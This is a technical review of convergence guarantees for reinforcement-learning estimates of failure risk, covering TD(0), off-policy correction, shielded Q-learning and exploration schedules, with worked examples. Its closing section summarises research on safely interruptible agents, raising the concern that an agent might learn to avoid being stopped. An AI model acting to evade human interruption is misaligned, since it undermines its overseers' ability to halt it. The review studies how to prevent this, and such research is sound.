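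*Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves convergence rates that hold with probability one for data from a single run. For a global learning rate of α/(n + 1)^η with η between 1/2 and 1, the squared error goes to zero faster than n^−ζ for every ζ below 2η − 1. For η = 1, ζ must be below the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − κ)α, where κ is the factor by which the average update contracts the error. In the single-state example κ = γ, so when γ = 0.99, α = 1 gives an error of about n^−0.01, matching the direct calculation. Raising the limit on ζ to 1 requires α of at least 50. If a table contains a state with a frequency of 0.001, the usual contraction argument gives κ = 1 − 0.001 · (1 − γ), so α must be at least 50,000.

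The theorem allows any norm, including the weighted maximum norm from the convergence proof, so it also applies to the undiscounted safety function of a finite chain if every run is certain to end and restarts take the process back to every state without a fixed cycle. However, a rate that holds with probability one gives no error bound at a particular step, because it applies only from some step onwards, and that step varies from run to run.

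Two other results concern linear features, where the limit may differ from the true values. Kobeissi and Berthier (2026), in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, assume independent samples, a discount factor below 1, a constant step size and averaging of the estimates. A constant step size works because the update is linear, so the estimates fluctuate around this limit and their average converges to it. The step size must be below 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The mean squared error after k steps is then of order 1/k, with a constant that does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. Earlier bounds of order 1/k all depended on this eigenvalue, and other researchers had described the dependence as generally unavoidable.

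For a table, the smallest eigenvalue is the frequency of the rarest state. Rare states are still a problem under the new bound, because it weights each squared error by the state's frequency. An error of 0.5 in a state with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error. To guarantee an error of at most ε in that state, the mean squared error must be below ε²/10,000, which brings back the factor of 10,000.

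Lee and Orabona (2026), in *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)*, drop the assumption of independent samples. They use one run, averaging, and a step size proportional to 1/(τ · log t · √t), where τ is the mixing time. With high probability, their measure of squared error after T steps is at most of order τ/√T or τ²/(ωT), whichever is smaller. When the values are stored in a table, ω is (1 − γ) times the frequency of the rarest state. Setting the step size requires knowing τ but not ω. With γ = 0.99, a rarest frequency of 0.001 and τ = 10, the second bound is smaller only after about 10¹² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

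| Result | Samples | Estimates | Learning rate | Guarantee | Effect of rare states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, simulator | Independent, from every state | Table | Constant or 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)n) | Largest error at a given step, with high probability | None, because all states have equally many updates |
| Chen and colleagues, single run | Markov | Table | Constant, set using the rarest frequency | Largest error at a given step, with high probability | Steps grow as 1/frequency |
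| Liu and colleagues | Markov | Table or linear features | α/(n + 1)^η | Rate with probability one, from an unknown step onwards | Require a larger α when η = 1 |
| Kobeissi and Berthier | Independent | Linear features | Constant, with averaging | Expected squared error at a given step | Count little in the error measure |
| Lee and Orabona | Markov | Linear features | Proportional to 1/(τ · log t · √t), with averaging | Weighted squared error at a given step, with high probability | Count little in the error measure and slow the faster rate |

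### High probability and probability one

A high-probability bound guarantees that the error after a given number of steps T is at most some stated size, except with a small probability δ. An engineer can directly use a guarantee that, after T steps, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true risk with probability 95 per cent. Convergence with probability one allows failure only on a set of runs with probability zero, rather than 5 per cent, but it does not specify how many steps are needed to reach a given accuracy.

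Convergence with probability one does not imply a high probability of accuracy after a given number of visits, or the reverse. The patrol estimate with a rate of 1/n converges with probability one, yet after a million visits it is almost certainly far too low. The earlier estimate that is wrong with probability 1/n at step n does not converge, even though it is exact with probability above 99 per cent at any given step after the hundredth. A series of high-probability error bounds implies convergence with probability one if the bounds shrink to zero and their failure probabilities have a finite sum over all steps.

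### Confidence regions

Most finite-time bounds contain unspecified or very large constants, so they show how the error scales but rarely give useful error bars. A confidence region instead uses the data to estimate the spread of the error. In *Statistical Inference for Policy Evaluation with Temporal Difference Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) construct such regions for averaged TD(0) with step sizes proportional to t^−α, for α between 1/2 and 1. The error of the average is approximately normal, and their algorithm estimates the covariance of that error as it learns.

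For a table, the approximate variance of the estimate for x after T independent transitions is

(1/T) Σ_y G(x, y)² · σ²(y) / μ(y).

G(x, y) is again the expected number of visits to y in a run from x, now discounted if γ < 1. The noise at y has variance σ²(y), and μ(y) is the share of transitions that start at y. Dividing by μ(y) makes the interval wide when important states are rare in the data.

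In the A–B chain, with two thirds of 10,000 transitions starting in A, the formula gives standard errors of 0.0045 for A and 0.0082 for B. The 95 per cent intervals are about 0.125 ± 0.009 and 0.25 ± 0.016. A claim that a policy is p-safe concerns every state at once, so it requires simultaneous intervals, which are wider and which Wu and colleagues also provide.

Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes discounting and independent samples, an assumption they call unrealistic. The gap between a confidence region's true and nominal coverage shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/3), where T is the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. They add that the guarantee is meaningful only once T exceeds a polynomial in the number of states, and that the smallest sufficient T is unknown.

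### Counting rare failures

Suppose that the true probability of failure is p and we estimate it by the share of n independent episodes that fail. The standard error relative to p is

√((1 − p)/(pn)).

For p = 1/10,000, a relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about a million episodes, which contain about 100 failures. A 95 per cent interval of ±10 per cent requires about 3.8 million episodes.

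A test often produces no failures. If the risk of failure per episode is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is therefore about 3/n, and supporting a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. A system with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test 5 per cent of the time, while a system with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would pass about 74 per cent of the time.

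In this situation, a TD(0) table that starts at zero stays at zero. The estimated variance is also zero, so the confidence region shrinks to a single point and appears to show that there is no risk. The bound of 3/n is still valid.

### When reusing estimates saves data

TD(0) can reduce the data needed when many starting states lead to the same danger. Suppose 100 starting states each lead to B or to the goal with equal probability, and the data contain 100 episodes from each. Counting failures separately for each starting state gives a standard error of about 0.033. TD(0) can estimate the risk at B from all the roughly 5,000 episodes that reach it. Each starting state's own episodes are then needed only to estimate how often it leads to B, which reduces the standard error to about 0.013.

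The saving can be much larger if a failure has several stages. Suppose a failure requires four steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, and the run otherwise ends safely. The risk is 1 in 10,000, so direct counting needs a million episodes for a relative standard error of 10 per cent. If a simulator can start in any stage, 3,600 transitions from each, or 14,400 in total, are enough to estimate the product of the four probabilities to the same accuracy.

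Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for least-squares TD, which estimates the transition probabilities from the data and solves the value equations directly. One of their examples is the probability of reaching one end of a row of n states before the other, which has the same form as a safety function. The data needed for a fixed relative accuracy can grow exponentially with n under direct sampling, but grows at most in proportion to n³ under least-squares TD. The theorem assumes that the starting points cover all states, that sufficiently likely transitions connect them, and that long jumps are very unlikely.

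The error depends heavily on the choice of starting points. When Cheng and Weare drew them from the process's long-run distribution, which gives little probability to the states between the common ones, the error grew exponentially with n. With 80 states, the data were usually insufficient to determine an estimate.

If every episode starts in the same state and runs to its end, reuse does not improve the estimate for that state at all. To see this, multiply each state's estimated equation by the number of observed steps from that state, and add the equations. For every state other than the start, the data contain as many arrivals as departures, so its estimate cancels. What remains is

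(number of episodes) × (estimate for the start) = number of failures.

The least-squares estimate therefore equals the share of episodes that failed. In the four-stage example, only one in a thousand ordinary episodes reaches the last stage, so an accurate estimate does require the million episodes.

TD(0) can do worse than least-squares TD because it makes one small correction at a time. Cheng and Weare expect it to converge very slowly when the rare event takes a long time to occur, as in the patrol robot example. Neither method helps if the failure is a single step with probability 1 in 10,000, such as the sudden loss of a sensor, because there are no intermediate states whose estimates could provide information. Estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent then takes about a million visits to the state where the failure occurs.

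## A test against exact values for the probability of reaching forbidden states

For a small chain, we can calculate the safety function exactly, hide the transition probabilities from the learner, and compare its estimates with the exact values. Mazumdar and colleagues ran such a test in December 2023. They gave each state its own learning rate α_t(x) and relied on Tsitsiklis's theorem for convergence, an early use of that theorem for a safety function. They had already presented an online method for learning safety functions at the European Control Conference that year. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, list the December study as due to be presented at the 2024 conference.

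Estimating a policy's risk with TD(0) normally requires running the policy, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Mazumdar and colleagues instead run a more cautious policy near the forbidden states and correct the estimates for the difference between the two policies. As before, the policy being assessed is the target policy, and the cautious one is the behaviour policy.

### Caution near the forbidden states

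A proxy set is a set of states that every run must pass through before it can enter a forbidden state. In the A–B chain, B alone is a proxy set, because only B leads to the hazard. The behaviour policy follows a safe sub-policy inside the proxy set and can explore freely elsewhere.

The justification is short. Let h(x, y) be the probability that a run from x enters the proxy set and does so first at y. Then

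S(x) = Σ_y h(x, y) · S(y),

where the sum covers the proxy states. The probabilities h(x, y) add up to at most 1, so S(x) cannot exceed the largest risk in the proxy set. In the A–B chain, h(A, B) is 0.5, which gives S(A) = 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.125. If every proxy state has a risk of at most p, the behaviour policy is therefore p-safe.

The policy is not completely free to explore outside the proxy set, because a run can leave the set and return. If the policy changed so that A always led to B, the risk at B would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, even though nothing at B had changed. The sub-policy must therefore keep the risk low whatever the policy does in other states.

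Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) give a formula for such a sub-policy. It requires a number T such that no run lasts more than T steps and, for each proxy state, one known action that never leads directly to a forbidden state. If the sub-policy takes this safe action with probability at least 1 − p/T, each step enters a forbidden state with probability at most p/T, so the probability of entering one during the whole run is at most p. For p = 0.1 and T = 5, the safe action needs a probability of at least 0.98.

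The example for this formula has five states. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3. In both, a risky action leads to the forbidden state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the goal. The safe action in state 2 leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2, and in state 3 it always leads to the goal. With p = 0.5 and T = 5, the formula gives a probability of 0.9 of taking the safe action. The risk is then about 0.094 in state 2 and lower elsewhere, far below the permitted 0.5.

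### Correcting for the difference between the policies

The cautious data contain too few risky actions. The December study corrects for this with the importance-sampling ratio ρ_t. The update is

S_{t+1}(x_t) = S_t(x_t) + α_t(x_t) · ρ_t · [c_t + S_t(x_{t+1}) − S_t(x_t)],

with a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden state, as before. In the study's example, the target policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, while the safe sub-policy takes them with probabilities 0.96 and 0.04. The ratios are 0.5/0.96, or about 0.52, and 0.5/0.04 = 12.5. In a hundred visits, the common action occurs about 96 times and the rare one four times, so each has a total weight of about 50, as it would under the target policy.

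Tsitsiklis's theorem still applies if we treat the ratio as part of the TD target rather than the learning rate. Each update then moves S_t(x_t) towards S_t(x_t) + ρ_t · [c_t + S_t(x_{t+1}) − S_t(x_t)] at rate α_t(x_t). The expected value of this quantity is the expected TD target under the target policy, and its variance grows no faster than the theorem allows. The target policy must be certain to terminate, and the behaviour policy must keep returning to every state and sometimes take every action that the target policy takes there.

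The correction removes the guarantee that estimates stay between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a failure after the rare action raises an estimate of 0.1 by 1.25 times its distance from 1, to about 1.23. Learning rates of at most 0.08 prevent this, but the convergence proof does not need such a limit.

For learning from another policy's data, the study cites a theorem from *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000). This theorem fits less closely because it concerns values of state-action pairs, updated only at the end of each episode. Its proof also relies on discounting to shrink the error, so as written it does not cover γ = 1.

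*Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Algorithms* (Graves and Ghiassian, 2022) compares the study's form of the update, which multiplies the whole TD difference by the ratio, with one that multiplies only the TD target. The two have the same expected change, because the average ratio is 1, but usually different variances. Suppose that in a proxy state the common action always leads to the goal, while the rare one leads to the hazard with probability 0.2 and otherwise to the goal. The risk under the target policy is 0.1. When the estimate is correct, the variance of the bracketed correction is 1.24 if the ratio multiplies only the target and 1.07 if it multiplies the whole difference. If the data came from the target policy, no ratio would be needed and the variance would be 0.09.

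Graves and Ghiassian compared both forms in ten learning algorithms on a collision task, with 50 runs of 20,000 steps each. An agent moves along a row of eight states and crashes if it moves forward from the last one. The target policy always moves forward. The behaviour policy also moves forward in the first four states, but turns away half the time in the last four, so only one episode in sixteen ends in a crash. Weighting the whole difference almost always gave faster learning and made a good step size easier to find. Turning away has a ratio of zero in this task, so weighting the whole difference leaves the estimate unchanged at those steps. The other form pulls the estimate towards zero at each of them and relies on the forward steps to pull it back.

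TD(0) needs only one ratio per update, because the estimate for the next state is already an estimate for the target policy. A method that uses the outcome of the whole run must multiply the ratios for every action in the run. Three rare actions in a row would give a weight of 12.5³, or nearly 2,000.

A learner can also avoid the ratio by storing a separate estimate for each action and averaging the estimates, weighted by the target policy's probabilities. Precup and colleagues proposed a multi-step method of this kind, called tree backup. They compared it with importance sampling on 100 randomly generated systems, each with 100 non-terminal states. Tree backup was the most accurate method in the medium and long term, while plain importance sampling was generally slow and had high variance.

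### Twelve states and ten million episodes

The December study applies its method to a system with 12 states, a threshold of p = 0.1 and ten million simulated episodes. It compares the estimates for both policies with exact values calculated from the transition probabilities.

| | Target policy | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities in the proxy set | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.96 and 0.04 |
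| Ratios in the update | 0.52 and 12.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Accuracy of the estimates | All within about 0.006 of the exact values | Seven of eight too low |
| Example of a large error | None | State 6: 0.0155, exact value 0.0314 |

The method is meant to estimate risk for the target policy, and these estimates are fairly accurate. An error of 0.006 could change whether the policy is judged 0.1-safe only if the risk in its most dangerous state were between 0.094 and 0.106.

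The estimates for the behaviour policy are worse, which is surprising because importance sampling should make the estimates in the other column noisier. In state 6, the estimate is less than half the true risk. This does not change the state's classification at p = 0.1, but an engineer using a threshold of 0.02 would wrongly accept it.

According to the study, the behaviour policy chooses uniformly outside the proxy set, which would give a risk of about 0.077 in state 1 and 0.081 in state 2. The exact values listed for these states fit only if the policy uses the probabilities 0.96 and 0.04 there as well. If the simulated policy differed from the one used to compute the exact values, some of the apparent errors might not be learning errors.

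### A learning rate that runs out

The study keeps the learning rate constant for the first five million episodes. After that, it divides the rate in each episode k by

1 + 10⁻⁶ · log(k + 1).

This divisor looks harmless because it is so close to 1, but the divisions accumulate. At the halfway point the natural logarithm is about 15.4, so every later episode divides the rate by at least 1.0000154. The rates therefore fall at least as fast as a geometric series, and halve about every 45,000 episodes. If α₀ is the initial rate, all the rates after the halfway point add up to at most

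α₀ / 0.0000154, or about 65,000 · α₀.

A state may be updated several times in an episode, but the expected number of updates is finite, so the sum of its learning rates is finite with probability one. If the schedule continued forever, it would violate the first Robbins–Monro condition, and Tsitsiklis's theorem would not apply.

| Episode | Learning rate, as a share of α₀ | Sum of all later rates, divided by α₀ |
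|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 65,000 |
| 5,100,000 | 0.21 | 14,000 |
| 5,300,000 | 0.01 | 630 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 5 · 10⁻³⁵ | 3 · 10⁻³⁰ |

Learning effectively stops once the remaining learning rates add up to less than 1. For a state visited once per episode, with any initial rate between 0.01 and 1, this happens after about 5.4 to 5.7 million episodes. The last four million episodes barely change the estimates. By the eight-millionth, the changes are too small to alter a number stored in standard double precision. Another ten million episodes would leave the estimate for state 6 at 0.0155.

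The schedule is a reasonable practical choice for a run of fixed length. The constant rate removes the influence of the initial guess, and the rapid decline then averages out much of the noise. For a state with one visit per episode, the final estimate is about as precise as an average of 260,000 independent observations. A schedule that kept the rate at 0.05 until the halfway point and then used 0.05/(1 + 0.0000154 · j) in the jth later episode would meet both conditions, but after ten million episodes its estimates would be only as precise as an average of about 3,100 observations.

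We can use the figure of 260,000 to check whether noise explains the errors. If one episode in ten visits a state, its estimate is about as precise as an average of 26,000 observations. For the target policy, with the variance of 1.07 from the earlier illustration, the typical error would be about 0.006, in line with the study's results. For the behaviour policy in state 6, the variance is at most 0.03, so the typical error would be about 0.001, but the actual error is 0.016. Noise would plausibly explain this only if fewer than about one episode in 500 visited state 6, so a discrepancy in the policy or the program seems more likely.

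The experiment can show how large the errors are after ten million episodes in one particular system, and it can reveal mistakes in a program or a calculation. The proof does not need experimental support, and no finite run can confirm or refute a theorem about the limit, because any finite sequence of learning rates can be continued so that it meets both conditions or so that it violates them.

Later work also departs from the conditions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use TD updates to estimate whether an agent can safely complete an option, which is a sequence of actions such as driving to the next intersection. One version stores the estimates in a table. When they train the table in advance, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves whenever progress stalls. If the number of updates between halvings stays bounded,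 the rates have a finite sum here too.

When the table learns during use, Ascari and colleagues fix the learning rate at 0.99 on one map and at 1 on the other. With a rate of 1, each estimate equals the latest target, which works if the outcome of each step is certain. But on the map with that rate, the agent has to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3, so an estimate can keep changing indefinitely wherever the repetition affects safety.

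### Failures during learning

The December study's title includes the phrase "without safety violation". Here, a violation means exceeding the limit on the probability of failure, not entering a forbidden state. Under the behaviour policy, the failure probability from each starting state is below 0.1, so every episode meets the limit, but some episodes still fail. The failure probabilities in the study's table average about 0.064. If the episodes are spread evenly over the starting states, ten million of them include some 640,000 entries into forbidden states. These entries do no harm in a simulation, but a physical robot could not survive them.

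Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) use similar language in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They aim for "constraint satisfaction during learning" without a model or simulator, and their constraints also limit expected cumulative costs, not the costs of single runs.

Caution reduces the failure rate, but it hardly changes the number of failures needed for an accurate estimate. In the earlier illustration, the rare action leads to the hazard with probability 0.2. The next table compares the amount of data needed for the same accuracy, with TD(0) under the target policy set to 1.

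| Data and method | Visits needed | Failures during those visits |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy, TD(0) | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious policy, ratio on the target only | 13.8 | 1.10 |
| Cautious policy, ratio on the whole difference | 11.8 | 0.95 |
| Cautious policy, separate estimate for each action | 11.1 | 0.89 |

This is because almost all the information about the risk comes from the rare action. With separate estimates, a relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 80 failures, however rarely the policy takes that action. A policy that takes it half the time reaches 80 failures in about 800 visits to the state. This rises to 10,000 visits if the policy takes the action 4 per cent of the time, and 400,000 if it takes it 0.1 per cent of the time. The cautious policy spreads the same damage over a longer period, which is useful if the engineer can repair the robot between failures or stop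 early once the risk is clearly too high.

### Actions that the learner never takes

A behaviour policy that never takes the risky action avoids failures but provides no data about them. In the five-state example, suppose the target policy chooses uniformly between the two actions in every state. Its true risk is 0.42 from state 1, 0.44 from state 2 and 0.40 from state 3. A behaviour policy that takes only the safe action in states 2 and 3 never enters the forbidden state, so every cost is zero and a table that starts at zero stays at zero.

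The learning rates can meet both conditions in every state, but the estimates still converge to the wrong values. With the study's form of the update, they converge to the risk of a policy that chooses only among the actions in the data. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it reweights updates, and an action missing from the data produces none. The conditions on learning rates concern visits to states, so state visit counts alone would not reveal the problem.

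Precup and colleagues exclude it by requiring the behaviour policy to give every action a positive probability in every state. The December study meets this requirement in the proxy set by keeping a 4 per cent chance of the other action. Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the conflict with safety and write that assessing a policy online is in principle possible only if the agent applies it.

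Experimental averages can hide the same gap. Precup and colleagues measured the mean squared error over state-action pairs but left out pairs that no episode had visited. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a safety analyst needs to know about the omitted pairs.

The learner does know its own policies and can count the actions it has taken, so it can at least calculate an upper bound. If we treat every untried action as certain failure, the equations for the uniform policy become

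S⁺(3) = 0.5
S⁺(2) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 · S⁺(3) = 0.55
S⁺(1) = 0.5 · S⁺(2) + 0.5 · S⁺(3) = 0.525.

The safe data therefore show that the risk from state 1 lies between 0 and 0.525, which includes the true value of 0.42. They cannot narrow this range further, because the risky action might always fail or never fail.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) contains a more general bound of this kind. Many results on learning from another policy's data compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, and depend on the largest ratio between these frequencies. This ratio is infinite if the data omit even one action that the new policy takes. The paper's bound instead adds the probability that an episode includes at least one poorly covered case. This added term is small if the new policy rarely takes untested actions, but in the five-state example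 the new policy takes them in more than half of all episodes.

### Simulators, models and earlier data

A simulator allows the learner to try dangerous actions without physical damage, as in the December study, but the resulting estimates describe the simulator and may be wrong for the real system. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, address this by calculating the highest possible risk if the true transition probabilities lie within a given distance δ of a known model. The distance measures how much probability has to move between states, and how far. They leave a version that learns online without such a model to future work.

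An exact calculation shows that the paper's numerical example contains an error. In state 7, the two actions lead to a forbidden state with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so a uniform policy has a risk of 0.5. The published value for δ = 0 is 0.35, which is the contribution of the second action alone. For the same reason, the published value for state 4 is 0.1 instead of 0.35, and the risk from state 1 should be about 0.33, not 0.17. The paper concludes that the system meets a limit of 0.5 for δ up to 0.25. With the stated probabilities, the worst-case risk in state 7 is 0.5 + δ, so the system exceeds the limit for any positive δ.

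Partial knowledge of the system can be enough for a learner to recognise a dangerous action before taking it. Ascari and colleagues use a logic program that calculates the probability that each action is safe in the current state, based on sensor readings and rules such as not driving into a pedestrian. The learner then needs experience only to discover where its actions lead. The method depends on correct rules, and the sensors in their experiments were free of noise.

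Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) replace TD(0) with estimated transition probabilities and add a safety margin to each estimated risk. An untried action has such a large margin that the algorithm counts it as dangerous, which leads to a long cautious phase. In the five-state example, with 10,000 planned episodes and their confidence setting, the margin for state 1 alone exceeds the limit of 0.5 until the learner has tried an action there about 4,300 times. Until then, it has to follow the safe sub-policy. But the policies the algorithm later chooses all meet the limit with probability at least 98 per cent.

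Data from earlier operation, including past accidents, can cover actions that nobody wants to repeat. If the data come from only one policy, theorists usually set a more modest goal. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that the learner then seeks a policy that performs about as well as the one that produced the data, using the most pessimistic value estimate consistent with the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) goes further and restricts learning to data with no visits to unsafe states. This avoids relying on untested actions, but it cannot determine the risk of a policy that takes them.

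Another option is to assume that similar states and actions have similar risks. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) express this assumption as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. A robot that has climbed several gentle slopes can then estimate the danger of a slightly steeper one before trying it. The assumption fails where the danger changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a cliff.

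## Proofs for policies that change during learning

The convergence theorem for TD(0) applies to one fixed policy. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, and each change alters the risk that TD(0) is estimating. In the A–B chain, suppose the robot can leave B fast or slowly. Moving fast leads to the hazard with probability 0.3 and to the goal with probability 0.3. Moving slowly leads to the hazard with probability 0.1 and to the goal with probability 0.5. Both actions lead back to A with probability 0.4. A policy that chooses each action half the time gives the same risk at B as before, 0.25. Always moving fast gives 0.375, and always moving slowly gives 0.125.

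Suppose the robot has left B 1,000 times, always fast, and its estimates are correct. It then switches to moving slowly. With a learning rate of 1/n, the expected estimate for B is still about 0.18 after another 9,000 visits, more than 40 per cent too high. If the policy switches back and forth every time the number of visits grows tenfold, the estimate swings forever, even though both Robbins–Monro conditions hold. The proof fails because its shrinking boxes surround the solution of a single equation, and each policy switch changes that equation.

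Researchers usually handle a changing policy in one of two ways. They learn the lowest achievable cost directly, which does not depend on the current policy, or they change the policy so much more slowly than the estimates that it stays nearly fixed while the estimates adjust.

### Learning the lowest risk directly

For an undiscounted risk, the Q-learning update for a state-action pair is

Q_{t+1}(x_t, u_t) = Q_t(x_t, u_t) + α_t(x_t, u_t) · [c_t + min_u Q_t(x_{t+1}, u) − Q_t(x_t, u_t)].

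At B, the solution is 0.125 for moving slowly and 0.325 for moving fast once and slowly afterwards. The target uses the lowest estimate in the next state, whichever action the robot takes there, so changing the robot's behaviour does not change the solution. But for the estimates to converge, the learner must try every action infinitely often in every state, and the Robbins–Monro conditions must hold for each state-action pair.

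### The proof for recovery-based shielding

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this idea to an agent with two policies. A task policy proposes actions that earn reward, and a backup policy learns to be as safe as possible. A shield, a mechanism that can override the agent, allows a proposed action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

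The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for each step into a failure state. Failure is permanent, so the cost recurs at every later step, and discounting begins only after the failure. A run that fails therefore costs 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however late the failure occurs. If p*(x, u) is the lowest achievable probability of failing after action u in state x, the values to be learned are

Q*(x, u) = p*(x, u) / (1 − γ).

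With γ = 0.99, they are 12.5 for moving slowly from B and 32.5 for moving fast. A long corridor before B would not shrink them, although it would shrink an ordinary discounted risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli's lemma states that the estimates converge to Q* with probability one if the table starts at zero, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair meet the Robbins–Monro conditions. The proof cites the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues and states that the Bellman equation has only one solution between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is false if the system contains a state like C. As with TD(0), the conclusion still holds because the table starts at zero, so the estimates for actions that keep the agent safe forever stay at zero. From any state where the agent cannot stay safe forever, every policy is certain to reach either failure or such a safe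 region, so the argument for certain termination applies there.

Because the values converge, the policy does too. The two actions at B differ in risk by 0.2, measured as a probability. Once both estimates stay within 0.1 of their true values, the safer action always has the lower estimate. Since there are finitely many states, this eventually holds in every state. If two actions are equally safe, the policy may keep alternating between them, but this does not affect the risk.

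As the backup policy settles, the estimated risk of each proposed action converges to its true risk, so the shield eventually classifies every action correctly. This requires the true risk to differ from the risk limit, because otherwise the estimate could keep crossing the limit. Once the shield's classifications are correct, the task policy learns by ordinary discounted Q-learning in which every blocked action has a value of zero, and it converges to the best values available under the shield.

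Goodall and Belardinelli also conclude that the shielded agent fails with probability at most ε if the limits ε_t add up to at most ε and the backup policy's initial risk is below ε. They bound the risk of each earlier step by ε_t in their proof, but a step chosen by the backup policy can carry more risk than that. Adding the backup policy's initial risk to the sum of the limits gives a bound of 2ε instead.

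### Visits to blocked actions

The shield conflicts with the assumption that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. When it blocks an action, the task policy's table receives an update with value zero, but the safety table is updated only from actions the agent executes. If the shield always blocks an action in some state and the backup policy never takes it, the safety estimate for that state-action pair stops changing.

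The estimate may then stay wrong forever. Suppose an action has a true risk of 0.01, the limit is 0.05, and the learning rate is 1/n at the nth attempt. If the first failure comes at attempt n, it raises the estimate from 0 to 1/n, which is above the limit for n up to 19. The action has about a 17 per cent chance of failing within those 19 attempts, in which case the shield permanently blocks an acceptable action. Estimates that are too low do less lasting damage, because the shield continues to allow the action and further data correct them.

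A backup policy that keeps exploring can restore the missing visits, and the one in the experiments does explore during training. But the shield does not check the backup policy's actions, so this exploration brings back some of the danger. If an action has any chance of causing immediate failure, trying it infinitely many times causes infinitely many failures with probability one. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* likewise points out that safety critics in general need to experience unsafe transitions to estimate risk.

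Goodall and Belardinelli do not resolve the conflict. They assume infinitely many visits in their lemmas without showing that these occur under the shield, and they leave this assumption out of the conditions listed in their main convergence theorem. Their experiments also depart from the conditions on learning rates, since the paper lists rates of 0.05 and 0.1 and mentions no decay.

In a small Pac-Man game with 8,124 states and a required safety probability of 0.99, the version that learns without a model reached 0.894, averaged over ten seeds and the last 100 training episodes. A version that was given the transition probabilities reached 0.997. The shortfall therefore probably comes from errors in the learned estimates or from exploration, rather than from the design of the shield.

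### Exploration that fades but never ends

A learner can explore less and less without ever stopping. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a learning policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and if its probability of choosing an action other than the one with the best current estimate goes to zero.

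One such policy explores by picking a random action with probability c/n at the nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. If there are two actions, the policy takes each with probability at least c/(2n) at that visit. These probabilities sum to infinity, so by an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner takes each action infinitely often with probability one.

Singh and colleagues used this to prove convergence for SARSA. SARSA's target uses the estimated value of the action the learner takes next, so SARSA estimates the values of its own changing policy. This target differs from Q-learning's only when the next action does not have the highest estimated value. The expected difference goes to zero as exploration fades, and their lemma allows such an error in the contraction argument. If γ < 1 and the learning rates for each state-action pair satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions,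 both the values and the policy converge to the optimum.

The guarantee again concerns only the limit. With c = 0.9 and two actions, the learner takes the apparently worse action at B only about six or seven times in the first million visits. The learning rate also has to be based on the number of visits to the state–action pair. If it were 1/n at the nth visit to the state, the expected sum of the rates used for the apparently worse action would be at most a constant times Σ 1/n², which is finite. This would violate the first Robbins–Monro condition, which requires the rates to sum to infinity.

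If exploration never fades, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore at the given rate. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the second action becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because exploration makes a later mistake more likely. Exploration also raises risk. If the robot at B explores in 10 per cent of its visits, it moves fast 5 per cent of the time and its risk is 0.1375. Q-learning still converges to 0.125, the robot's risk if it stopped exploring.

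### Interruptions that do not end exploration

Some early AI safety work faced a similar problem with human overrides. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as one that learns the same policy whether or not people interrupt it during training. They were concerned that an agent might learn to avoid being stopped. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to several agents.

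Q-learning suits this purpose because, given the state and action, an interruption does not affect the cost or next state used in the Q-learning target. Plain SARSA is unsuitable because its target also uses the next action, which may come from an interruption. A variant that draws this action from the uninterrupted policy avoids the problem. When several agents learn independently, interruptions of one agent can also affect what the others learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore have every agent discard the steps in which any agent was interrupted.

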